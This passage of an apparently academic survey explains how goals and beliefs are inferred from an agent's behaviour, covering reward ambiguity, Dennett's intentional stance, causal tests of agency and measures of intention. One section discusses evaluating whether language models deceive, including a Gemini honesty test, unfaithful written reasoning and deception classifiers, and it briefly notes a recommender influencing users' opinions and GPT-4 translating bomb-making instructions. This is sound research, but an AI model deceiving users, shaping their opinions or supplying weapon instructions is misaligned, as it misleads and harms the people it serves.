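Even when a system is clearly an agent, its behaviour may fit very different beliefs and goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, illustrate this with a poker player called Alice. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls.

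If Alice bets against Bob in a card game, she may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him by flattering his ego, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. Both explanations treat Alice as rational, but they attribute opposite goals to her. So we can be certain that she is an agent and still not know what she wants.

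### Rewards that explain the same choices

Work on inverse reinforcement learning usually represents a goal as a *reward*, a number for each state of the world or each action, and assumes that the system maximises its total reward over time. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many different rewards can make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is the same everywhere, for example zero, so every policy earns the same total and is optimal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that we need a further principle to decide which systems pursue goals in a meaningful sense, because a zero reward fits any system whose outputs we are willing to call decisions.

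Ng and Russell also worked out exactly which rewards fit. Suppose a policy always takes action a₁. It is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_a gives the probabilities of moving between states under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the total reward for following the policy forever from each state. The first bracket compares where a₁ leads with where a leads. The condition therefore requires that no single departure from the policy leads to a higher total reward.

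For a mouse that always goes to the right-hand side of a box, when it could go left, this reduces to

reward on the right ≥ reward on the left.

The mouse may like the right side (1 and 0), fear the left side (0 and −5), or not care at all (0 and 0).

Ng and Russell chose among such rewards with two heuristics, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. The first is to prefer rewards that make the observed action much better than the next best, and the second is to prefer small rewards that are zero in most states. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the first heuristic on its own assigns a reward of 1 to the right side and −1 to the left. This answer is definite, but the mouse's behaviour does not show that it dislikes the left.

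Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding 3 to each, leaves the mouse's preferences unchanged. The rest matters once circumstances change. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* that rewards that explain the same behaviour may lead to different behaviour in a new setting. Suppose cheese and a warm lamp are both on the right. If we move the lamp to the left, a mouse that wants warmth will go left, while one that wants cheese won't. An observer who could watch an optimal system in every possible environment could remove all the ambiguity that matters.

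### One mouse, three explanations

That remedy works only if the system is optimal, and people and mice aren't. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked what an observer can infer about a system of unknown rationality. They divided the explanation of a policy into a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the system's rationality, biases and mistakes. They also assumed the observer already knows the complete policy, so no further observation could help.

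Suppose a mouse must go left or right in each of three boxes. We can explain its choices by assuming a rational planner that values cheese at 1, an empty side at 0 and a cat at −5. We could also flip the sign of every value and assume an anti-rational planner that always takes the worst option, or assume a planner that ignores values.

| Box | The mouse goes | Rational planner (values left, right) | Anti-rational planner (values left, right) | Planner that ignores values |
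|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat left, cheese right | right | −5, 1: takes the higher | 5, −1: takes the lower | "In this box, go right" |
| Cheese left, cat right | left | 1, −5: takes the higher | −1, 5: takes the lower | "In this box, go left" |
| Cat left, right side empty | right | −5, 0: takes the higher | 5, 0: takes the lower | "In this box, go right" |

In the second explanation, the mouse loves cats and is so perverse that it always runs away from them. This explanation agrees with the first in every box anyone could build, because the two reversals cancel out. The third explanation fits whatever the mouse values, so any reward at all is compatible with any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also described a version in which the reward does all the work: the mouse gets 1 for doing exactly what its policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, and takes whatever pays most at once. (The specification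 theorem for deterministic policies relies on a similar trick.)

Orseau and colleagues' method is open to the same reversal, because they treated every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose a mouse with two options goes to the cheese ten times out of ten. The likelihood of this behaviour is 1/11 if the mouse's goal is to reach the cheese, and also 1/11 if its goal is to avoid the cheese and it chooses wrongly every time. With four options, the likelihood under "avoid the cheese" falls to about 1 in 650,000, because a mouse making random errors would be unlikely to make the same one every time. Baker and colleagues excluded the reversal by assuming that better actions are always more likely.

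Reversing the mouse's values is more than a change of notation, because the difference matters as soon as somebody acts on them. Engineers often describe a controller as minimising costs, and nobody thinks that the controller hates what it is doing. But an owner who believed the second explanation and wanted to be kind to the mouse would give it a cat. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned about artificial assistants that infer what people want and then pursue it for them. They drew on an earlier result that if an assistant has no information about which reward is the right one, for any policy it follows there is some possible reward on which it does at least half as badly as it possibly could.

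### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

We might hope to exclude the contrived explanations because they are complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest program that produces them, and argued as follows:

1. Applying a planner to its reward yields the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
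2. A few extra instructions turn the policy into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward for following the policy.
3. These contrived pairs are therefore about as short as any pair that fits.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so the intended pair and its reverse are about equally short.

Suppose the shortest program for a policy has 10,000 bits, and each of these conversions adds at most 50 bits. Then every pair that fits has at least 9,950 bits, and the contrived ones have at most 10,050.

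The number of bits a conversion needs depends on the programming language. One could devise a language in which the intended pair has a one-character name, but Armstrong and Mindermann would not call such a language reasonable. They also found that penalising running time doesn't solve the problem. Penalising the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, since all of a contrived pair's complexity can be in the other part.

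They conjectured, but did not prove, that for human beings the intended pair is longer than the contrived ones, because a full account of someone's goals and biases contains a great deal of detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete account would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and change their minds when someone argues with them, so a complete description of a policy doesn't determine which of its parts are mistakes.

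The conjecture is plausible for people but much less so for a chess computer. The shortest program for the computer's policy may well be one that searches for winning moves. If so, "it wants to win and plans well" is about as short as any other explanation, and simplicity doesn't favour a wrong explanation over it. But simplicity doesn't rule out "it wants to lose and plans as badly as possible" either, because that explanation is about as short.

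### Two translations, and a crossword

W. V. Quine had reached a related conclusion about language in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word may mean "rabbit", but it may also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", since one is never present without the other. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first have to decide how to translate "same". A different translation of "same" can compensate for a different translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could disagree even though both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct, which he called the *indeterminacy of translation*. A change of planner compensates for a change of reward in much the same way.

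Dennett accepted Quine's conclusion and applied it to beliefs. He held that two interpretations of a person may work equally well, with no deeper fact about which one gives the person's real beliefs, but he thought serious cases would be very rare. In *Intuition Pumps* (2013) he printed a small crossword that he had composed so that two different sets of answers fitted all the clues, and neither is the real solution. Such a puzzle is hard to make even when it is tiny, and interpreting a person's whole life is like solving a vastly larger one.

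This reply works well against mild indeterminacy. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of someone who arrives at the office and says he has left his keycard at home. There may be no exact answer to whether he believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface, but this hardly matters, because all the candidate beliefs lead to much the same behaviour and goals.

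The crossword reply is weaker against Armstrong and Mindermann. A crossword rarely has two solutions because its clues are fixed. Letting the planner vary is like letting the solver rewrite the clues, which makes a second solution easy to produce however large the puzzle is. Dennett keeps the clues fixed by assuming that the system is rational and wants what it ought to want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a premise a *normative assumption*, meaning a view about which goals are likely, or what counts as roughly rational, that we can't derive from observation alone. They argue that people must share many such assumptions, because we often agree about what somebody wants and when they are being foolish.

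Dennett justified his assumption of rationality partly by arguing that natural selection doesn't favour creatures that want to be eaten. But a mouse that loved cats and always did the opposite of what it wanted would behave like an ordinary mouse and leave just as many descendants. Any reason for denying that ordinary mice are like this has to come from something other than their behaviour or survival.

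### What narrows the choice

If we know any two of a system's beliefs, goals and actions, we can often make a reasonable guess at the third. With animals, we usually start from the goals. Smith and colleagues mention the biologists' "four Fs" (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating), which are decent guesses at an animal's goals in most situations. If a hungry dog walks past an open cupboard full of food, it probably doesn't know the food is there.

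We can also vary the circumstances. If Alice could see Bob's cards, we would know what she believed about his hand, and her choice would show whether she wanted to win. This test assumes that she is rational, so it can distinguish between the two accounts of Alice but not between the two accounts of the mouse.

The third kind of evidence comes from inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote two short programs that Alice might be following. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the estimate is *below* one half. Anyone who read the program would know whether she wanted the money. But this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and the quantities in a brain have no names. We would have to find out which quantity responds to the cards and which to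 Bob's behaviour, and then whether a high value makes her call or fold.

### Working out beliefs from known goals

If we know a system's goals and its policy, we may be able to work out its picture of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. They define a *world model* as an estimate, within some margin of error, of the probability that each action leads from any given state to any other.

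The assumed world has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The assumed agent sees the full state, never acts at random, and accepts goals as instructions, including sequences ("first this, then that") and alternatives ("either this or that"). For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

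The method offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose we want to know how often a lever releases a pellet, and the true figure is 30 per cent. We give a robot the goal of either turning left first and then getting at most k pellets from ten pulls, or turning right first and then getting more than k. The chance of at most two pellets is 0.38, and the chance of at most three is 0.65. A robot that maximises its chance of success will therefore turn right when k is 2 and left when k is 3. From this change of direction alone, we can infer that the lever releases a pellet between about 26 and 35 per cent of the time.

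For a true probability p, the error is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.068 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents they trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error was low and shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

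The length of the goals is essential. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues only goals that its first action must achieve immediately, even an optimal policy need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. Otherwise the agent could toss a coin whenever it had two options, and we would learn nothing from its choices. The extension also covers agents that can't see the full state of the world, even when all states look alike to them. This part of the result is weaker than it sounds, because the goals in the proof refer to the real states. The agent needs to know the relevant probability for its first choice, but can then move at random and reach its goal without ever knowing that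 it has. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world at all.

The theorem recovers the true probabilities, which match the agent's beliefs only where those beliefs are correct. Richens and colleagues showed that the same method recovers the agent's own model if we assume instead that its choices are nearly optimal according to that model. But this assumes that the agent has a model. We also supply the goals, and a robot that wanted something else might turn left or right for different reasons. The method is therefore a good way to learn what a system believes only if we have other grounds for thinking the system is cooperative.

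### Language models

Smith and colleagues argue that language models are harder to interpret than animals because we are unsure of their goals as well as their beliefs, so we can't determine either from their actions alone. Training adjusts a model to predict text or earn reward, but we can't assume the model wants to do either, just as we can't assume an animal thinks about spreading its genes. A model's apparent beliefs also change easily with the prompt. In an ordinary conversation the model only produces text, so we can't check what it says against what it does, as we can with a person. If it contradicts itself, we have only two statements and no obvious reason to treat either as the sincere one.

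In one test of honesty, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was. The test counts this as dishonest, but the reply read like a short story, describing the agent snapping to attention and holding the President's gaze. When asked who would write prompts like those in this test, the model often suggested an AI safety researcher. When models were told to stop role-playing, they nearly always did.

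In another experiment, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. It was very difficult to get Gemini to admit to being anything else, but not when the prompt told it only to *pretend* to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues took this as evidence that the first prompt had changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false statement was not a lie. That seems a fair reading, but a model determined to lie would also keep claiming to be Qwen.

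Evidence from inside the model is of limited help. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and if this includes a plan to mislead the user, there is little doubt that the answer is deceptive. But the written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer. Researchers have also trained classifiers to detect deception from a model's internal activity, but to check such a classifier they need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest, and telling these apart is the problem the classifier was meant to solve.

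Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) proposed in *Role play with large language models* attributing beliefs and goals to the character a model is playing rather than to the model. In twenty questions, one of their examples, a person who says she has thought of an object has normally settled on one, but a language model usually hasn't. If we make the model generate its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. So if it answers "a teapot", it would be wrong to say that the model had believed all along that this was the answer.

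A follower of Dennett can object that an actor has beliefs and plans of their own, separate from the character's, but Shanahan and his co-authors deny that any such actor exists behind a model's characters. If they are right, and we can reliably predict the system by attributing the character's goals to it, then on Dennett's definition the system has those goals. Shanahan's reading fits best where the character changes with every prompt, as in the White House example. It fits less well where a model keeps the same character across very different conversations and acts in that character, for instance by editing files or spending money. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models in settings like these, where what a model does can conflict with what it says.

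## Testing whether a system adapts to the consequences of its actions

Someone who only watches a system may never learn whether it would behave differently if its actions had different results. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This definition excludes the rock in the pipe. It includes a firm that sets the price it expects to bring the most profit, because the firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

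The definition elaborates Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent to act. Kenton and colleagues (2022; journal version 2023) stated the definition in the mathematics of cause and effect, so that experiments could in principle determine whether something is an agent and what its goal is.

### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A *causal graph* is a diagram of variables, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The arrows run from the mouse's choice to its position, and from its position to whether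 it gets the cheese.

An *intervention* changes a variable from outside, and the arrows show what else will change. If you pick up the mouse and put it on the right-hand square, you change its chance of getting cheese but not the choice it made.

This graph doesn't show how the mouse came to have its policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore gave each variable a *mechanism variable*, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the ice (the value of p), the mechanism for getting cheese is where the cheese tends to be (the value of q), and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. The graph with these variables added is called a *mechanised causal graph*.

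Scientists often assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. For instance, some countries are more mountainous than others, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same in all of them. This assumption fails for agents. The mouse's policy, for example, depends on the ice and on where the cheese tends to be. The mechanised graph therefore has arrows from both of these mechanisms to the policy, pointing from the consequences of the choice back towards the choice.

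Suppose the mouse faces the same situation repeatedly and can learn from earlier trials. Its behaviour can then adapt to the consequences of its actions without anything travelling backwards in time. Changing a mechanism means changing it in every trial, then recording what the mouse does once it has finished learning. Changing an ordinary variable means interfering in one trial after the learning is over, when the mouse can no longer adapt. Moving the cheese permanently can therefore help show whether the mouse is an agent, but moving it once, out of the mouse's sight, cannot.

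### What the mouse should do

If the mouse chooses to go right, it gets the cheese in two cases: when the cheese is on the right and it doesn't slip, and when the cheese is on the left and it does. Its chance of success is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it goes left, its chance is 0.30. The table shows how the better choice depends on the two mechanisms.

| Chance of not slipping (p) | Chance that cheese is on the right (q) | Success if it goes right | Success if it goes left | Better choice |
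|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |

A mouse that wants cheese will head the other way if it knows that the cheese has switched sides, or that it now slides the wrong way on the ice three times out of four.

An experimenter can easily miss adaptation. The advantage of going right is 4(p − ½)(q − ½), so the better choice changes only when p or q crosses one half. If the experimenter lowers q from 0.9 to 0.6, the mouse should still go right, with a success rate of 0.55. If q is exactly one half, changing the ice has no effect on which choice is better. We need to try large changes under different background conditions before concluding that a system doesn't adapt.

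### Cutting links to find the goal

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. To find out which outcomes an agent values for their own sake, Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm cuts causal links and checks which responses survive:

1. Take any two variables, mechanisms included. Hold all the others fixed, vary one of the two, and draw an arrow to the other if its probabilities change. Repeat this for every pair, in both directions, and for every combination of fixed values.
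2. Take each arrow from one mechanism to another. Make the outcome that the first mechanism governs have no further effects. If the second mechanism still responds to the first, mark the arrow as *terminal*.
3. Restore those effects, and make the variable that the second mechanism governs have no effects instead. If the second mechanism still responds to the first, remove the mark.

For the ice, step 2 means breaking the link between the mouse's position and the cheese. The experimenter could toss a coin after every trial and give the mouse cheese on heads, wherever it was. The mouse's position would then have no effect on whether it gets cheese, so it would stop adapting to the ice. The arrow from the ice to the policy is therefore not terminal.

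Getting cheese has no further effects in this graph, so there is nothing to cut, and the policy still responds when the cheese moves. Step 3 then breaks the link between the mouse's choice and its position, for example by having a machine carry the mouse to a random side. The mouse's choice now makes no difference, so the mouse stops adapting to the location of the cheese. This confirms that it was adapting because of what its choice would bring about, and the arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy stays terminal.

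The experiment would give a different result for a mouse that liked the right-hand square itself, perhaps because it was warmer. That mouse would ignore changes in where the cheese was. It would keep adapting to the ice even when a coin decided whether it got cheese, so the arrow from the ice would be terminal. We might never have told the two mice apart from ordinary trials in which the cheese was nearly always on the right.

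But the experiment doesn't remove the reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann described. A mouse that hated cheese and always chose the option it liked least would adapt to every one of these changes exactly as an ordinary mouse does. Cutting links shows that cheese is what matters to the mouse's policy, but we still have to assume that the mouse is trying to get it.

### From terminal arrows to agents

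The second algorithm turns the marked diagram into a list of agents, their decisions and their goals. For every terminal arrow, it labels the variable at the receiving end a *decision* and the variable at the other end a *utility*. It labels all other variables *chance* variables. The mouse's choice is a decision, the cheese is a utility, and the mouse's position is a chance variable that the mouse uses to get the cheese. If there are no terminal arrows, the algorithm identifies no agents.

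It then groups decisions and utilities into agents by following the terminal arrows in either direction. If the mouse made two choices in succession, both for the sake of the same cheese, terminal arrows would connect both to the cheese and they would belong to one agent. Two mice in separate boxes, each after its own cheese, would form two unconnected groups and count as two agents. (In a common machine-learning design, this grouping finds two agents where one plausible diagram has only one.)

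The mechanised graph can also show influence that doesn't appear in an ordinary diagram. Some researchers worry that systems that recommend content will push people towards extreme views, because the clicks of people with such views are easier to predict. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, and others had suggested rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions would then earn the system no reward, so they judged the design safe.

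Kenton and colleagues pointed out that whether a recommender system adapts to its effect on people's opinions depends on where its model of users comes from. Engineers usually build such models from records of past clicks. If people reacted differently to what they saw, the records would differ, and so would the model, the rewards and finally the system's policy. A system trained with such a model therefore adapts to how its recommendations change people's opinions, which Kenton and colleagues read as a sign that it may be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. The ordinary causal diagram doesn't show this, because it is the same however the engineers built the model.

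### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues proved that the two algorithms together recover the correct diagram, with every decision, utility and agent in its right place, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. *Separate agents.* Each agent has at least one decision that can affect one of its own utilities, and no two agents' decisions and utilities are linked in a way that would merge them into one group.
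2. *Optimal choice.* After any change to the mechanisms, every agent does what is best for it in every situation, given what the other agents do.
3. *Consistent tie-breaking.* If two policies are equally good, the agent always picks the same one.
4. *Only decisions adapt.* No mechanism other than an agent's policy has a terminal arrow pointing to it.
5. *Free experiments.* The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

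Tie-breaking matters because the algorithm repeatedly creates situations in which nothing depends on the agent's choice. If an indifferent mouse happened to switch sides when the experimenter changed the ice, the algorithm would count the switch as a response to the change.

The fourth assumption is that only an agent's policy adapts for the sake of later effects. Kenton and colleagues distinguish agents from other things by this kind of adaptation, so the assumption comes close to assuming their definition. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether the definition is a good one. It shows that experiments of this kind will find the agents if the world consists of ideal agents and ordinary mechanisms.

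Kenton and colleagues considered the assumption of separate agents the most restrictive, and described two cases where it fails. In one, a robot helps a person whose preferences it must infer from what the person does. Both have the same utility, so the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. That might be acceptable for a close team, but the algorithm can also merge enemies. In the other case, the only outcome in the graph is whether a cat catches a mouse. Both animals adapt to whatever affects this outcome, so terminal arrows connect both to it, and the algorithm treats them as one agent.

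In the other case, one agent's choice affects only the other's utility. Suppose an owner gives her dog a treat if it sits, and that she wants it to sit and doesn't mind what the treats cost. Giving a treat does nothing for her, since the dog has already sat, but her *policy* of giving treats benefits her because the dog adapts to it. The algorithm holds the dog's policy fixed while it tests the owner's, so she has no reason to change anything. It therefore identifies the dog as an agent but classifies the owner as part of the dog's surroundings.

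In practice, the assumption of optimal choice is likely to fail first, because even a single mouse makes mistakes and sticks to old habits. If the chance of not slipping fell from 0.75 to 0.45, going left would become the better choice, but only by 54 per cent to 46, and the mouse might need hundreds of trials to notice.

Kenton and colleagues say that the algorithm can still find a decision under weaker conditions. The graph must include the agent's goal or some step towards it, the goal must matter enough to shape the policy, and the experimenter must be able to change which policy is best in a way the agent can respond to. A mouse that goes the right way nine times out of ten would easily pass when the cheese moved. However, these weaker conditions don't guarantee that everything the algorithm labels a decision is one.

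The number of experiments is a more serious obstacle. With twenty binary variables, there are 380 ordered pairs to test, and up to 262,144 settings of the other variables for each pair. That makes almost 100 million experiments, and each one that changes a mechanism must last until the agent has finished learning. Better search methods would need fewer. Kenton and colleagues posted a summary of the paper online, and in the discussion that followed, one of them said the work was valuable mainly because someone could run the experiment in principle, which makes arguments about agents more precise. That seems right, since nobody yet has a procedure that lists the agents in an unfamiliar system.

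### Thermostats and frozen policies

An existing thermostat is not an agent on this definition. If someone replaced the heater it controls with a cooling unit, the thermostat would still switch the unit on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder.

But if the thermostat's designers had known about the change, they would have wired it the other way round. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They reason similarly about reinforcement learning. A policy frozen after training usually doesn't adapt when the effects of its actions change, so it generally doesn't count as an agent. The training process does count as one, because retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy.

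Judging a thermostat together with the process that created it isn't very informative. That process includes engineers, who are already agents, and by the same reasoning a teapot together with its makers is an agent. The wider test is more informative for training and natural selection, which can adapt behaviour to its consequences without anyone planning each change. A researcher can check a trained policy by training again with the cheese on the left and seeing whether the new policy goes left, but nobody can rerun the evolution of mice.

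A reader of the paper's online summary asked whether a spinal reflex, such as pulling a hand away from a flame, counts as a policy. A coauthor replied that the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision "by evolution", much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The coauthor wanted to distinguish such cases from "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. Humans would qualify, because we can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't. Dretske had similarly contrasted thermostats with animals that learn.

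A system can adapt without outside help with little intelligence. Suppose an engineer adds a rule to the thermostat that swaps its two outputs if the room gets colder after ten minutes of "heat". The thermostat can now handle the cooling unit, so it passes the causal test. But it still has no concept of a room or a boiler, and an engineer can still predict it easily from its wiring. By Dennett's standards it is barely more of an agent than before, which suggests that the causal test and the intentional stance pick out somewhat different systems.

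### Adapting within a single episode

The conclusion about frozen policies assumes that the system stops learning when its training ends. We can see how much the conclusion depends on this assumption by replacing the mouse with three robots with frozen policies.

One robot always goes right. If the cheese moves to the left, it keeps going right, so it clearly doesn't adapt.

Another has a camera and goes towards the cheese wherever it is. When the cheese moves, it does well without changing its policy, because it applies the same rule, "go towards the cheese", to a different observation. If the ice starts to throw it the wrong way three times out of four, it will keep heading towards the cheese and usually miss it.

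The last robot also has a camera, but it makes eleven practice moves before each attempt and counts how often it ends up where it was heading. If it mostly ends up on the opposite side, it heads away from the cheese. It judges the ice correctly about 97 per cent of the time, whether p is 0.75 or 0.25. It adapts to what its actions do even though its program has not changed since training.

Whether this robot is an agent depends on what we call its policy, which the definition doesn't specify. If the policy is the complete rule for what to do after every possible history, it is the same on any ice, and the robot fails the test. The robot passes if the policy is only the rule it follows after its practice moves, because the ice changes that rule.

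Kenton and colleagues showed how to simplify the graph of a system that faces the same situation repeatedly. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses among the levers of a slot machine, and its policy in the second round depends on which lever it pulled in the first and what it won. We can leave the first round's choice and winnings out of the graph and draw an arrow directly from the machine's pay-out rates to the second round's policy. Merging the two rounds then gives a graph in which the policy depends on the pay-out rates, as it should for an agent. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) developed this into a general method for turning a full description of learning over time into a description in terms of goals, and compared the two descriptions with Dennett's physical and intentional stances.

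This works less well when the situation doesn't repeat. Another reader of the online summary objected that people can change their policy after a single event, and that others take this into account. For example, someone who burns a hand on a stove may never touch one again. Here an ordinary variable within one episode affects the mechanism, and there is no clear boundary between acting and learning.

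Language models can pick up a new task from instructions and examples in a conversation while their parameters stay fixed. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues used Dennett's classification of creatures by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They thought language models probably belonged to the last and highest group, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt. Several of them had also worked on the earlier paper, so its conclusion about frozen policies should not be taken to cover every model with fixed parameters. It applies to the robot that always goes right, but not obviously to a system that can find out what its actions do.

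MacDermott and colleagues also suggested measuring how quickly a system adapts. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. Measuring speed seems more useful than asking whether a frozen policy is an agent without saying how long it has to adapt. The robot with practice moves adapts within an episode, while the robot that always goes right adapts only when someone retrains it.

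### From adaptation to intention

Similar experiments can help determine which effects of an action an agent intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good as the one it chose. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them.

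In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth 10 to him, losing the garage is worth −3, and he doesn't care about the car. Starting the fire is then worth 7 and doing nothing is worth 0. If he were certain to get the money anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and he wouldn't start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

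People often act for several reasons at once. Suppose Alice gives to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her taxes. If each benefit is worth 2 to her and the gift costs 3, giving is worth 3 overall. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be worth only 2 and she would still give, but with two guaranteed it would be worth 4 and she would keep it. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove her reason to give, and count every outcome in any such set as intended. Each pair of benefits is such a set, so all three benefits are intended. The charity's newsletter, which she will also receive, is not, because guaranteeing it never changes whether she would give.

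Intention also depends on what the agent believes. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to cause it in that way, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle. To apply the definition, we therefore need to know what the agent believes about cause and effect.

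Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives a procedure for recovering these from an agent that adapts well to many interventions. It mixes two interventions that call for different choices and finds the mixture at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose we want the mouse's estimate of q, the probability that the cheese is on the right. We leave the cheese alone in a fraction m of trials, put it on the left in the rest, and let the mouse learn m. With its usual footing, the mouse should go right only if m × q is more than one half. If we try many values of m between 0 and 1 and the mouse switches from left to right at 5/9, its estimate of q is ½ ÷ 5/9, or 0.9.

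Ward and colleagues also gave a version of their definition that uses only behaviour. In this version, an agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when we guarantee that outcome. They proved that the two versions agree if the agent does what is best for it under every intervention and departs from its alternative policy only when it gains from doing so.

Ward and colleagues applied this version to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During one program's training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program still carried on to the far right, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. A program trained with coins in many places did change course, and Ward and colleagues concluded that it had intended to get the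 coin. Both programs were presumably no longer learning during testing, so adaptation here means responding to something visible within an episode. Ward and colleagues acknowledged that such programs may not be agents in the strict sense.

Experiments with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, show how hard it is to guarantee an outcome without changing anything else. A user told the model that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. It told him to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it intended to get him medical attention. In another test, the model translated bomb-making instructions from French into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that the model intended to teach him.

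Ward and colleagues offered two explanations. The model may not have recognised what it was translating until the added sentence named the explosive. Or it may have known all along, and the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. We can't tell from the experiment which is right because, whereas we can move a mouse's cheese without telling the mouse, we can only guarantee an outcome in a conversation by telling the model about it, which may also change what it believes or wants.

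## Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

A yes-or-no test for goal-directedness can't show that a mouse that always finds the cheese pursues it more reliably than one that finds it nine times out of ten. A tiny fault may also reverse the test's result, as a loose switch in a thermostat does in Virgo and colleagues' test. A sharp line fits badly with Dennett's view that belief comes in degrees.

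In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead proposed a numerical measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. They also objected that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm, which two of them had helped to write, finds an agent in a causal model of a mouse only if the model is drawn with mechanism variables. MEG needs only the ordinary causal graph.

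### From a goal to a prediction

To find out whether a goal predicts behaviour, we first need to know what behaviour it predicts. "The system always does what is best" is too strict, because a system can pursue a goal clumsily. The calculation therefore allows for every level of competence:

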